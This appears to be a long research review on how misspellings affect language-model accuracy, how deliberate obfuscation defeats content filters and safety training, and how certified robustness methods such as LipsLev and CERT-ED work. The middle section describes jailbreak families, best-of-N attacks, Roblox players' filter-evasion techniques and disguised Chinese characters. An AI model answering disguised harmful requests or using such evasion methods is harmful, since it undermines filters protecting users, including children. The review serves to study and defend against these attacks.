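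The researchers ran 18 versions of Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute's OLMo models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on tasks in up to 12 languages. They misspelt 10%, 40% or 70% of the words. With 10% misspelt, scores barely fell on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but the Qwen models lost about five points, from a little over 50%, on answering questions about a passage. Scores fell most on translated school mathematics, where the Qwen models dropped from about 40% to 27% with 70% of the words misspelt, and the Gemma models from about 48% to 33% with 40% misspelt. These losses occurred even though the numbers in the problems were left intact, but they were much smaller than the fall to 19% that Zhu and colleagues saw in Qwen3.5-9B with only 30% of words altered.

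The kind of typo matters almost as much as the number. Zhao and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics problems with 40% of the words misspelt. It solved 26.0% when the errors ignored the keyboard layout, 36.2% when they came from Wikipedia's edit history, and 42.7% when they came from the researchers' own typing simulation. Realistic typos probably appear in models' training text, so studies that insert random letters will overstate how much accuracy typists lose.

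Larger models were more robust to typos in some families. At a typo rate of 10%, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score and the largest lost 3.7%. OLMo showed a similar improvement with size, but Qwen showed no trend. Language mattered more than size. The Gemma models scored slightly higher on misspelt English than on clean English, but lost 10.6% of their score in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. Instruction tuning raised scores without making the models more robust to typos, and adding worked examples to the prompt didn't narrow the gap between clean and misspelt text either.

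*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* tests models on 35,030 Korean exam questions with 5% to 25% of the syllables altered. At 25%, more than half of all three-syllable words would contain an error. The largest drop in accuracy was 10 points, for the 7.8-billion-parameter version of LG's EXAONE. Greater size did not prevent losses. The 2.4-billion-parameter EXAONE lost less to swapped letters than the 7.8-billion-parameter version, and two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, also lost accuracy.

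Swapping the letters within a syllable lowered EXAONE's accuracy from 47.2% to 41.4%, averaged over all five rates, while deleting spaces lowered it only to 46.9%. Of the 729,755 real Korean input errors the researchers examined, half were spacing errors, which have almost no effect on accuracy, and 1.8% were the swaps that lowered it most. A test that gives each type equal weight therefore exaggerates the typical loss of accuracy.

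Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on misspelt questions in all four models of the main Korean experiment, which seems to contradict the GPT-5.4 result, but it also raised accuracy on clean questions. SK Telecom's A.X-3.1-Light went from 46.2% to 52.5% on questions with wrong keys and from 49.5% to 57.1% on clean ones, so the gap grew from 3.3 to 4.6 points. When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out its steps, it similarly gained a lot on clean mathematics but still lost 20 points to letter swaps. Reasoning seems to make up for typos by raising accuracy on all questions, misspelt or not.

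People usually type Japanese in Latin letters, which software converts into Japanese script, so one wrong key can yield an unrelated string. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions, altering a tenth of the eligible characters or words. Average accuracy was 60.9% without errors. Swapped keys lowered it by 4.7 points, wrong keys by 6.7, and wrongly chosen homophones by 0.4. English words typed in Japanese mode or in wide characters did not lower it.

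The homophone result is surprising because those errors put a different word in the sentence. In one question, the converter replaced "currently" with "original sin", which is pronounced the same way, and the model still answered correctly because the rest of the question made the meaning clear. The study's key slips were more severe than real ones, since the program swapped any two vowels or consonants in a word, adjacent or not, and a typist would often notice the resulting nonsense before sending it.

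Older models also lose accuracy to misspellings. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) collected misspellings that Wikipedia's editors had corrected and inserted them into test data for nine models in six languages. Average losses ran from 2.3 to 4.3 points. The models lost less than one point when sorting voice-assistant requests by purpose and about five when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues found. One reason may be that some of these edits replace a word with a different real word, and in the second task a small word can change the answer. The amount of training text seemed to matter more than model size here. A 300-million-parameter version of Google's mT5 lost less than the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM and Falcon, which were trained on much less text, although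 mT5 also scored lower on clean text and so had less to lose.

### How often people mistype

The researchers in all of these studies chose the typo rates, and none measured how often people misspell words when they write to a language model. The Wikipedia misspellings are real, but Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues decided how many to insert, which came to 8% to 15% of tokens. The Korean corpus records which errors people make but not how many words they typed correctly. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) comes closest to live use. People and AI agents shared chat rooms, and the researchers ran a spell-checker over the messages. People made about twice as many spelling errors as the agents, but the paper gives no rate per word. One of the agents came close to the human level, which suggests that the spell-checker was counting more than typing mistakes.

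So we can't tell from this evidence how far the error rates in the tests exceed those in real typing. A rate of 10% means five misspelt words in a fifty-word message, which seems like unusually careless typing, and rates of 40% or 70% seem too high for anyone's typing. The 5% setting is the closest to an ordinary rate. Here are Qwen3.5-9B's scores under keyboard errors, in percent, from the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

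| Question set | Clean | 5% of words | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 87.8 | 84.5 | 80.3 | 68.8 | 54.9 |
| PIQA | 89.2 | 80.5 | 72.5 | 60.8 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 86.3 | 77.0 | 69.3 | 53.9 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K | 84.5 | 76.0 | 70.6 | 46.1 | 19.1 |

With typos in 5% of the words, the model loses between 3 and 9 points. If the loss shrinks in proportion at lower rates, one misspelt word in a hundred would lower its score by one or two points. Both the proportional loss and the one-in-a-hundred rate are guesses, and the 3-to-9-point range may come from tests that also altered the answer options. Some measured losses are larger. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that typos in 5% of the words took Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. That is a larger drop than the same model had at that rate on any of the four test sets used by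 Zhu and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues modelled only physical keyboards, and point out that touchscreens and automatic correction produce different errors. Automatic correction removes many misspellings, but sometimes leaves a correctly spelt word that the user didn't mean.

### Damaged form and lost information

Much of the disagreement between these studies and the evidence of tolerance comes from treating two kinds of typo as one. Some typos damage only the form of a word. "Expkains" isn't a word, "explains" is the only plausible word near it, and the sentence confirms the guess. Other typos destroy information that the text gives nowhere else, as when a writer who means 48 apples types "84 apples".

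The harm a typo does depends on the surrounding text as well as on the typo. Replacing "currently" with "original sin" did no harm because the Japanese question still had only one sensible reading. Zhu and colleagues tested this directly on mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added. They misspelt either words needed for the solution or an equal length of the irrelevant text. Misspelling the needed words lowered accuracy by 21 points, while misspelling the irrelevant text lowered it by 2.5, although both drew attention to the fragments.

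This explains why DeepSeek's reasoning model coped so well with the scrambled problems of Zhuo and colleagues, which kept all their letters and numerals. It also explains why tasks with plenty of redundancy, such as sorting requests by purpose, lose almost no accuracy. Language models still lose accuracy on damaged text, most clearly when letters are missing or wrong, when the model is small, or when it was trained on little text in the language. GPT-5.4's losses on BoolQ, PIQA and HellaSwag are the best evidence that the newest models share the problem, but that evidence is weaker than the headline average suggests, because each set had only 100 questions and the source doesn't discuss the answer options.

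The distinction also limits what better engineering can do, because no tokenizer can recover the intended number when someone types 84 instead of 48. Zhu and colleagues recommend building robustness into how a model represents text, for example by letting it fall back on characters or bytes. That might help with misspelled words, though noisy English hurt the byte-level model that Altıntaş and colleagues trained nearly as much as it hurt the others.

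### Average cost or worst case

For accidental errors, an operator wants to know the expected loss of accuracy, which is how often users make each kind of error multiplied by how often that error makes the answer wrong. Random testing estimates this, and Zhu and colleagues present their own results this way. Worst-case tests don't, because they search for the most damaging errors, which typists don't do. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) reports that one deliberately chosen character edit lowered the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 38.6%, and eight lowered it to 19.2%. These figures describe what an opponent could do, and an operator who used them to estimate the effect of careless typing would spend money on the wrong problem.

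A robustness certificate, which is a proof about the worst case, suits a filter that sorts messages into "harmful" and "harmless", because one character should rarely change the label. It is the wrong goal for a system that answers questions, since a model whose answer to an arithmetic problem provably stayed the same after any one-character change would have to ignore the digits.

Average-case testing, though, needs to use errors in the proportions people actually make them. The Korean corpus and the keyboard comparison both show how much a careless choice can shift the result. Tests should also leave numbers and answer options unchanged, or at least report them separately. Even then, an average can hide a rare error with serious consequences. If a nurse types 51 mg instead of 15 mg, the message is still readable. Neither a more robust model nor a proof of robustness would recover the dose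 she meant, but a program that flags unusual doses can ask her to confirm it.

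## Deliberate obfuscation against filters and safety training

The security case for character-level robustness is about people who choose which words to misspell, so it holds even if accidental typos don't make language models worse at arithmetic. The case is stronger if large models can read badly misspelled text as well as optimists think, because a disguised request gets a useful answer only from a chatbot that can read it.

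The filter may be unable to read obfuscated text that the generating model can read. The generating model may also understand the request and answer it, although it would have refused the same request in plain spelling. These failures have different causes, and fixing one does not fix the other.

### Unread by the filter, unrefused by the model

The filter fails because it recognises disguised words less well than the model or person receiving the text. A changed letter breaks up the tokens that a guard classifier has learnt to react to, while the generating model still works out the word from its context. The same failure occurs on chat platforms, where the filter checks messages between people, because people read disguised words easily.

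The second failure can happen even in a service with no filter. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, cites a 2023 analysis by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt that names two causes of successful jailbreaks. One is competing objectives. Training teaches the model both to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests, and a prompt can set one against the other. The other cause is mismatched generalization, which means that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand.

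Obfuscation mostly exploits mismatched generalization. A model's pretraining data includes misspelt, encoded and multilingual text. Safety training uses far fewer examples, and presumably most of them use ordinary spelling. The model can therefore read harmful requests in many forms that it has had little training to refuse.

Research on the internal workings of models makes this more plausible. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the parameters that enable a model to write harmful answers. For each parameter, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the likelihood of a set of harmful answers. They did this by multiplying the parameter's value by its gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes as the parameter changes. They spared the parameters that also mattered for ordinary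 tasks and zeroed the highest-ranked of the rest.

Zeroing roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks. The models kept most of their general abilities but followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions. They could still recognise a harmful request and explain its dangers. Recognising harm and writing a harmful answer therefore seem to rely on partly different parameters, and a model that understands a request won't necessarily refuse it. This evidence applies to obfuscation only by analogy, because the main attacks in the study bypassed the refusal directly and left the request in plain text. The models were also fairly small (8 to 32 billion parameters).

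Both failures occur only if the generating model can read the damaged text. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) reports that harder encodings raised the attack success rate only on GPT-4o, the one model tested that could still decode them, although smaller models sometimes recovered enough of a request to answer it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues found the same dependence in transcripts from three Claude models. How well a model decoded the text correlated strongly with how accurately it answered (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5, the strongest of the three, decoded several encodings that the small Haiku 4.5 could not.

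Small models that resist heavily disguised prompts mostly do so because they can't read them, and that protection weakens as models improve. DeepSeek's reasoning model solved 90% of school mathematics problems with the letters of every word shuffled, and attackers rely on this ability to read scrambled text.

### Disguised Chinese and twelve current models

Chinese is a good test of filters because writers can disguise its characters by separating or replacing their visible parts. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested how well 12 general-purpose models moderate text disguised in this way, prompting each model to label a post. Most of the models date from 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

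The researchers took 980 posts from three existing collections and gave each post one of four labels. Hostile posts attack an identity group, abusive posts attack someone on other grounds, benign posts do neither, and the rest are too unclear to judge. Hostile and abusive posts count as harmful. Annotators also marked the words that determine the label, such as an insult or the group it targets. The researchers then altered only those words, only the surrounding text, or both.

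They altered characters in two ways. Decomposition writes a character as its component parts side by side, roughly like typing "cl" for "d" in English. Cross-script substitution replaces parts of a character with look-alike symbols from other writing systems. Most models received each post both as text and as an image of the text. Each of the 176,916 evaluations compared a model's label for an altered post with its label for the original under the same prompt and format, and all of them drew on the same 980 posts.

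With obfuscation, the models missed 6.1 percentage points more of the harmful posts and wrongly flagged 4.7 points more of the other posts. Making the moderator stricter therefore wouldn't fix the problem, since it would add to the false alarms. When the researchers altered both the key words and the surrounding text, the share of harmful posts missed rose by 12.5 points.

Wang and colleagues also report that the models kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original posts, but this figure overstates the damage. The models matched the reference labels on only about half of the originals, so losing 24.3% of those correct decisions would lower accuracy by about 12 points. Accuracy fell by only 5 points, so the models must have switched from a wrong label to the right one on about 7 pairs in every hundred. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm because it reflects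 changes in both directions. The reference labels are also shaky. Before the annotators reconciled their differences, their agreement score was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Altering the key words did slightly more damage than altering the surrounding text. The models kept 77.3% of their correct decisions when the key words were altered and 81.6% when the surrounding text was altered. The gap hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the number of altered characters. This is what one would expect if moderators rely on particular words.

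The comparison is fair only if people can still read the altered text. Two annotators saw 572 altered forms without context and named the original character 99.1% of the time. The researchers had already discarded forms they found unreadable, so a high score was likely. Judging from the published percentages, only about 30 of the 572 were cross-script forms, the kind that hurt the models more in plain text, so the evidence that people can read those easily is weaker than the 99.1% figure suggests.

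The models differed far more than the averages suggest. The table shows the share of originally correct decisions that each model kept when the researchers altered both the key words and the surrounding text. The results are for plain text, a general prompt and a subset of 157 posts.

| Model | Decomposition | Cross-script substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2 | 85.4 |
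| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.1 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 82.0 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.5 | 63.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3 | 62.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.6 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2 | 48.0 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9 | 43.3 |

Each figure is based on roughly 90 to 110 posts, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the best and worst results are still informative. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking. The two Gemini models barely changed their decisions, so current models can cope with this kind of disguise. Size alone doesn't make a model this stable, since Intern-S1-Pro, with a trillion parameters, did worst, and Qwen3-VL, with 32 billion, did much better.

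The researchers also asked each model to write out the characters and the likely intended message before choosing a label. With their main settings, the first mistake came in copying the characters for about 25% of the altered posts, in recovering the message for 12%, and in choosing the label for 33%. The models' answers already differed from half the labels before the posts were altered, so the last figure doesn't show that models understand disguised abuse and still misjudge it.

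Telling the models that the text might contain disguises raised the share of correct decisions they kept by only 1.0 to 1.4 points on plain text. Showing them a picture of the text helped with fully altered cross-script posts (74.1% kept, against 66.7%) but hurt with decomposed ones (70.2% against 77.8%). Only ten of the models could read pictures. The gain on cross-script posts makes sense because a look-alike symbol resembles the right character in a picture but reaches the model as an unrelated token in plain text.

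This benchmark probably understates what a determined sender could achieve. It applied fixed rules and never tried a second disguise after the first one failed. It also tested large general-purpose models rather than the small guard classifiers often used for filtering, which would presumably do worse.

### Players who try again

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Brown and colleagues, 2026) documents senders who do try again. Roblox is a game platform with nearly 144 million daily users, many of them children, and its chat filter replaces flagged words with hash signs before other players see the message. The researchers recorded the public chat of four popular games during 2024 and 2025 and used text-recognition software to transcribe the video. They collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked part or all of 88,273 messages, about 4%.

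To learn how people get around the filter, the researchers chose 94 users, each with at least seven masked messages, from different games and with different rates of being caught. They read 12,612 messages and stopped once further users revealed no new techniques. They sorted the techniques into six classes: splitting a message over several lines, rewording it, altering the spelling of a word, using code words, replacing letters with digits or symbols, and testing one variant after another to find out what the filter allowed.

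Only altered spelling and substituted symbols are clearly character-level techniques. The most frequent technique in the sample was splitting a message over several lines. A filter that read every misspelling correctly would still miss this, because no single line need contain anything objectionable. Better character-level robustness would therefore block some of the techniques these players used, but not the most common one.

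The order of the messages makes this evidence stronger than a count of odd spellings would be. Roblox's young players misspell words constantly, as Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge, and the text-recognition software adds its own mistakes. But when the filter masks a word and the same player immediately sends a changed version, the change is almost certainly deliberate. Players can also see from the hash signs which attempts failed. They are adaptive attackers in a modest way, with no technical knowledge and no tools beyond a keyboard. They write for human readers, so the argument that typos no longer matter for large language models doesn't apply to them.

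Kaushik and colleagues give no rate for any class of evasion, and their data can't be used to estimate how common evasion is among players in general, because they selected 94 users whom the filter had already caught repeatedly. The examples were chosen to reveal new techniques, so they can't be used to calculate how often a misspelling succeeds. The other half of the study searched for harmful conversations that escaped the filter. Its figures are lower bounds because the language model that did the first sorting found only about 71% of the unsafe conversations in a hand-labelled sample. Of the conversations it flagged in that sample, 69% were false alarms.

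### Disguised requests to small models

To measure the refusal failure, researchers have to send disguised requests directly to a model with no filter in front of it. Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven open models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, Google and Microsoft this way in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. They have 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the newest, Microsoft's Phi-4, dates from December 2024.

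Each model received 250 prompts, 50 from each of five families: direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, commands that claim to cancel the model's instructions, and obfuscation. Phi-4 then judged each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal, or confused (the model had failed to understand the request). Niloy and Rahaman counted harmful and partly harmful answers as successes.

By that count, obfuscation succeeded on 62.3% of attempts, hypothetical framing on 53.4%, role-play on 14.0%, cancelled instructions on 8.0% and direct requests on 7.7%. Obfuscation also varied least across models, from 56% to 72%, while hypothetical framing ranged from 18% to 94%. Four of the models refused all 50 direct requests but gave at least partly harmful answers to 56% to 64% of the disguised ones. This is what one would expect if the models could read the disguised requests but their refusals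 failed to trigger. The evidence would be stronger if the study had compared the same requests with and without a disguise, but it reports only rates for whole families of prompts.

There is little reason to trust the 62.3% figure. Only 25 of the 350 answers to disguised requests (7.1%) were fully harmful. Phi-4 judged all the models' answers, including its own, but it was given only the first 500 characters of each and was lenient. A preliminary check by a person without expert training found much lower rates of harm. Niloy and Rahaman also decided to include partly harmful answers in the figure after they had seen the results, and they call it provisional.

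The ranking of the families is more reliable than the rates. Obfuscated prompts made up a fifth of the total but produced 25 of the study's 45 fully harmful answers, a rate of 7.1% against 1.4% for all other prompts. These counts are small, however, and one model, Mistral-7B, gave 22 of the 45 answers.

Even this doesn't isolate misspelling, because the obfuscation family combines changed letters with encodings of the whole message and requests in other languages, with no separate rate for each. The study is also weak evidence on whether larger models refuse more reliably. Larger models tended to give fewer harmful answers, but with seven models the trend could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and the largest had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model.

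Larger models from the same period were also vulnerable. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) report that in 2024 GPT-4o, since superseded, gave harmful answers to 89% of requests when they tried 10,000 random variations of each. The success rate per request can be very high even when the rate per attempt is tiny. If each variation had an independent 1 in 4,500 chance of success, the chance that all 10,000 would fail is (1 − 1/4,500)^10,000, or about 11%. Real requests differ in difficulty, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how a model can refuse a disguised request almost every time and still offer little protection against someone with unlimited attempts.

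### Whether the answers are any good

Getting past a refusal doesn't necessarily give an attacker a useful answer, because a model that also has to decode a strange message may answer the question badly or answer a different one. In 2024, this was a reasonable argument for not being alarmed by such attacks.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, began with a complaint about how other researchers counted success. Many papers claimed that their attacks worked nearly every time, but they often counted any answer that wasn't an explicit refusal. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published attack with a claimed 43% success rate on GPT-4, they got mostly vague or incoherent text. They proposed a score that also takes the quality of the answer into account:

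score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A fluent answer with no concrete information might get 0 for being specific and 1 for being convincing. It would score 0.5, whereas a simple test for refusals would count it as a complete success. The score had almost no bias when compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers, but searching for stock refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on the same 0-to-1 scale.

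They then tested whether jailbreaks themselves make a model less capable. Refusals make it hard to separate willingness from ability, so they ran two tests in which refusal plays no part. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developer had removed its safety training, using 313 forbidden questions. Then they tried the same jailbreaks on GPT-4o, using 171 harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusal in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers. Souly and colleagues thought unusual encodings were especially damaging, though they based this on reading the answers.

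Their average score understates what a persistent attacker could achieve. When an attacker tried every jailbreak on every question and kept the best answer, the mean score for GPT-4o was 0.95. The most effective jailbreaks in the set used another language model to reword the request, so character-level tricks contributed little to this near-perfect score.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues asked the question again in May 2026 with newer models and found that the loss had shrunk. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which encode the text, to harmless multiple-choice questions in five sets of biology tests. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked deployed systems. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five Claude models, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy.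 Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as it could.

Differences in method explain part of the disagreement between the 2024 and 2026 studies. The 2024 study gave GPT-4o exam questions without worked examples and used mainly published attacks, while the 2026 study used ten prompting strategies to help each attack. But this can't explain the trend within the 2026 study, where every model faced the same attacks and questions. Both studies can be right about the models they tested. A jailbreak makes a task harder, mostly because the model has to decode the text and then reason about the result, and stronger models can handle the extra work. The 2024 finding still describes Haiku 4.5 fairly well.

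Even the strongest models show some loss, mainly on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the question set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary experiment on a longer task that required the model to act on its own over many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% on average. The loss may therefore still be large for anyone who wants a disguised model to carry out a project rather than answer a question. The study covers only one company's models, and it uses harmless questions in place of harmful ones, on the assumption that the loss is the same.

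The researchers also tested the jailbreaks against the filter that Anthropic runs in front of its strongest models, using 25 harmful biology requests. Most almost never got past it. Some complicated encodings got through in 52% to 92% of cases, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Only one attack both got through in 92% to 100% of cases and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. It came from an automated search against the filter and left the question itself in plain text, so it didn't depend on misspelling the question.

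## What a certificate of typo robustness guarantees

The success rates in the attack studies depend on which disguises the researchers or players tried. A certificate covers every change within its limit, including disguises nobody has thought of. Researchers can mostly prove this much stronger claim only for small classifiers and small numbers of edits.

### The guarantee in symbols

Write f for the classifier, x for a text and y for the label that f gives it. Let d(x, x′) be the edit distance between x and another text x′. The classifier has a certificate of radius k at x if

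f(x′) = y for every text x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ k.

Most classifiers compute a score for each label and output the label with the highest score. The margin is the score of label y minus the highest score among the other labels. The guarantee holds if the margin stays above zero for every text within k edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use this form in their proofs.

"Every text" is a large set even when k is 1, because an attacker can put any character anywhere. In AG-News, a collection of short news items that classifiers sort into four topics, a single item can have up to 85,686 altered versions at distance 1. At distance 2 it can have roughly half the square of that, or 3.7 billion, which is too many to check one by one. A method from 2019 kept the set small by allowing only replacements with neighbouring keys, which left at most 722 versions of an item. Such a proof covers one common kind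 of typo, but not missing letters or the other replacements an attacker could use to disguise a word.

Certificates also differ in what they count as an edit. RanMASK (2023) covers only replaced words, so its guarantee no longer applies if a single word is inserted. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies large language models, counts replaced tokens. A typo often splits one token into several, and a guarantee for replacements doesn't cover this change in sequence length.

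A guarantee can also cover less than its description suggests. Text-CRS, a 2024 method, certifies robustness to deleted words, but it measures a deletion partly by how far the words move. Deleting the first word of a text with n words shifts each of the others by one place and sends an empty slot to the end, for a total movement of 2(n − 1) places. Huang and colleagues point out that a Text-CRS certificate can cover a movement of at most n places. Since 2(n − 1) is greater than n when a text has more than two words, they calculate that Text-CRS can't guarantee the label of any such text against the deletion of one arbitrary word. They were promoting a rival method, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

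A guarantee against word changes also gives one against character edits, but the reverse generally does not hold. A single character edit changes at most two words, as when a space is added or removed. A radius of two words therefore covers any single character edit, as well as any number of typos within any two words. A radius of two characters does not cover replacing even one word, unless the new word is spelt almost like the old one.

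### Bounding how far one edit can move the score

Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed their method, LipsLev, for small convolutional networks, which process text through a short sliding window. Their networks turn each character into a list of 150 numbers. The network computes 100 features at each position of the window, which covers ten characters (five for one of the text collections). It then adds up each feature over all positions and takes a weighted sum of the totals to score each label.

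The proof needs a Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change for each unit of change in its input. Here the output is the margin and the unit is one character edit:

|margin(x) − margin(x′)| ≤ G × d(x, x′).

To find a value of G that is certainly large enough, LipsLev follows the effect of one edit through the network:

- Inserting or deleting a character adds or removes one list of numbers, so the change is at most the size of the largest list. Replacing a character changes the text by at most the difference between the two most dissimilar lists.
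- The changed character falls inside the window at up to ten positions, so this layer can multiply the change by at most the combined size of its ten sets of weights.
- Setting negative features to zero and adding features up over the text can't enlarge the change.
- The last step multiplies the change by at most the difference between the two labels' weights.

G is the product of these limits. After the first step the text is no longer a string of letters, so ordinary edit distance doesn't apply. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the ERP distance instead, which also counts insertions, deletions and replacements but weights each one according to the size of the numbers involved rather than counting it as 1.

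The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down, for whichever rival label gives the smallest result. Suppose a classifier scores a message 3.1 for "spam" and 0.7 for "not spam", so the margin is 2.4. If G is 1, each edit lowers the margin by at most 1. Two edits leave it at 0.4 or higher, but three could take it to −0.6 and flip the label, so the radius is 2. If G were 3, the radius would be 0. The radius is a lower bound, and the label may stay the same after many more edits.

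This calculation is useless for networks trained in the ordinary way. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, a normally trained network was 87.2% accurate, but its G was 129, and LipsLev could certify none of its answers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's limit during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. This gave 7.2% certified accuracy at one edit but cut clean accuracy to 66.6%. Giving every sentence the more common label scores 55.7%. A milder penalty on G kept clean accuracy at 81.6%, but LipsLev could then certify only 0.1% of the sentences.

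The table gives percentages for four text collections. The third column comes from trying every possible single edit, and the fifth from Charmer, an automated attack that searches for damaging edits. LipsLev can measure the size of a list of numbers in three ways, and each row uses the one that certified the most texts at one edit.

| Collection | Clean accuracy | Correct under every single edit | Certified at 1 edit | Correct under attack with 2 edits | Certified at 2 edits |
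|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.80 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 (review sentences) | 69.69 | 45.22 | 18.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 59.77 | 5.90 |
| Fake-News (news articles) | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 79.33 | 75.33 |

On AG-News, LipsLev certified 38.80% of the items at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. The exhaustive check shows that 62.07% withstand any single edit, so the proof fails to certify about 23% of the items even though the classifier is robust on them. This happens because the proof multiplies the worst cases of the layers together, and no real edit produces the worst case in every layer at once. At distance 2, the true share of robust items is between 13.93% and 46.47%.

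LipsLev is fast, though, taking about a hundredth of a second per AG-News item on a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), against 29 seconds for the exhaustive check. Interval bound propagation, an older technique that tracks the range of values each number in the network can take, took 32 seconds and certified 29.10%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had to adapt this technique to insertions and deletions, and their version works only for one edit.

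The Fake-News row looks far better than the others, but it comes from only 50 articles. On 1,000 articles, a LipsLev network certified 88.9% at one edit, 24.1% at five and 4.3% at ten. The Fake-News results are better partly because the articles are long. The AG-News items that LipsLev certified at one edit averaged 259 characters and the rest averaged 228, and SST-2 showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. The network's design probably helps too, because it adds up evidence over the whole text while the effect of one edit stays the same size.

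### Deleting words and taking a vote

The other main method, CERT-ED, works with any classifier without access to its internals. Huang and colleagues released it in August 2024 and published it at EMNLP that year. It extends randomized deletion, a 2023 method that an overlapping group built to detect malware and that could handle only two labels. Both are forms of randomized smoothing, in which a program classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority answer.

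CERT-ED deletes each word of the text independently with a fixed probability p, such as 0.9, and a classifier labels what is left. Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, and trained it further on texts with words deleted in the same way. The classifier labels 1,000 copies of the text, each with its own random deletions, and the most common label becomes the prediction. Another 4,000 copies are used to estimate each label's score, which is its share of the votes among all possible copies. Because the scores are estimates, the program uses a lower bound for the top score and an upper bound for the runner-up's, so the certificate holds with 95% probability.

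The radius in words is

r = floor(log_p((2 + runner-up score − top score) / 2)).

The reason the formula works is that deletion can remove the evidence of tampering. Suppose an attacker replaces r words. In a share p^r of the copies, the program happens to delete all r of those positions, and what remains is the same as if the attacker had never touched the text. The classifier can't behave differently on those copies. On the remaining share, 1 − p^r, the proof assumes the worst, which is that every vote for the top label moves to the runner-up. The top score can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r and the runner-up's can rise by at most 1 − p^r. The label survives as long as

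top score − runner-up score > 2(1 − p^r),

and solving for r gives the formula.

With p = 0.9, a top score of 0.95 and a runner-up score of 0.05, the fraction in the formula is (2 + 0.05 − 0.95) / 2 = 0.55. The logarithm of 0.55 to base 0.9 is 5.67, so the radius is 5. Since 0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59, five replaced words can shift at most 41% of the votes, leaving the top label with at least 54% and the runner-up with at most 46%. Six replaced words could shift 47% and reverse the result. With scores of 0.80 and 0.20, the radius would be 3.

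The guarantee also covers inserted and deleted words, because an attacker gains the most from each edit by replacing a word. Huang and colleagues prove this. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that need less computation, but it builds on their result and also treats an attack made only of replacements as the worst case.

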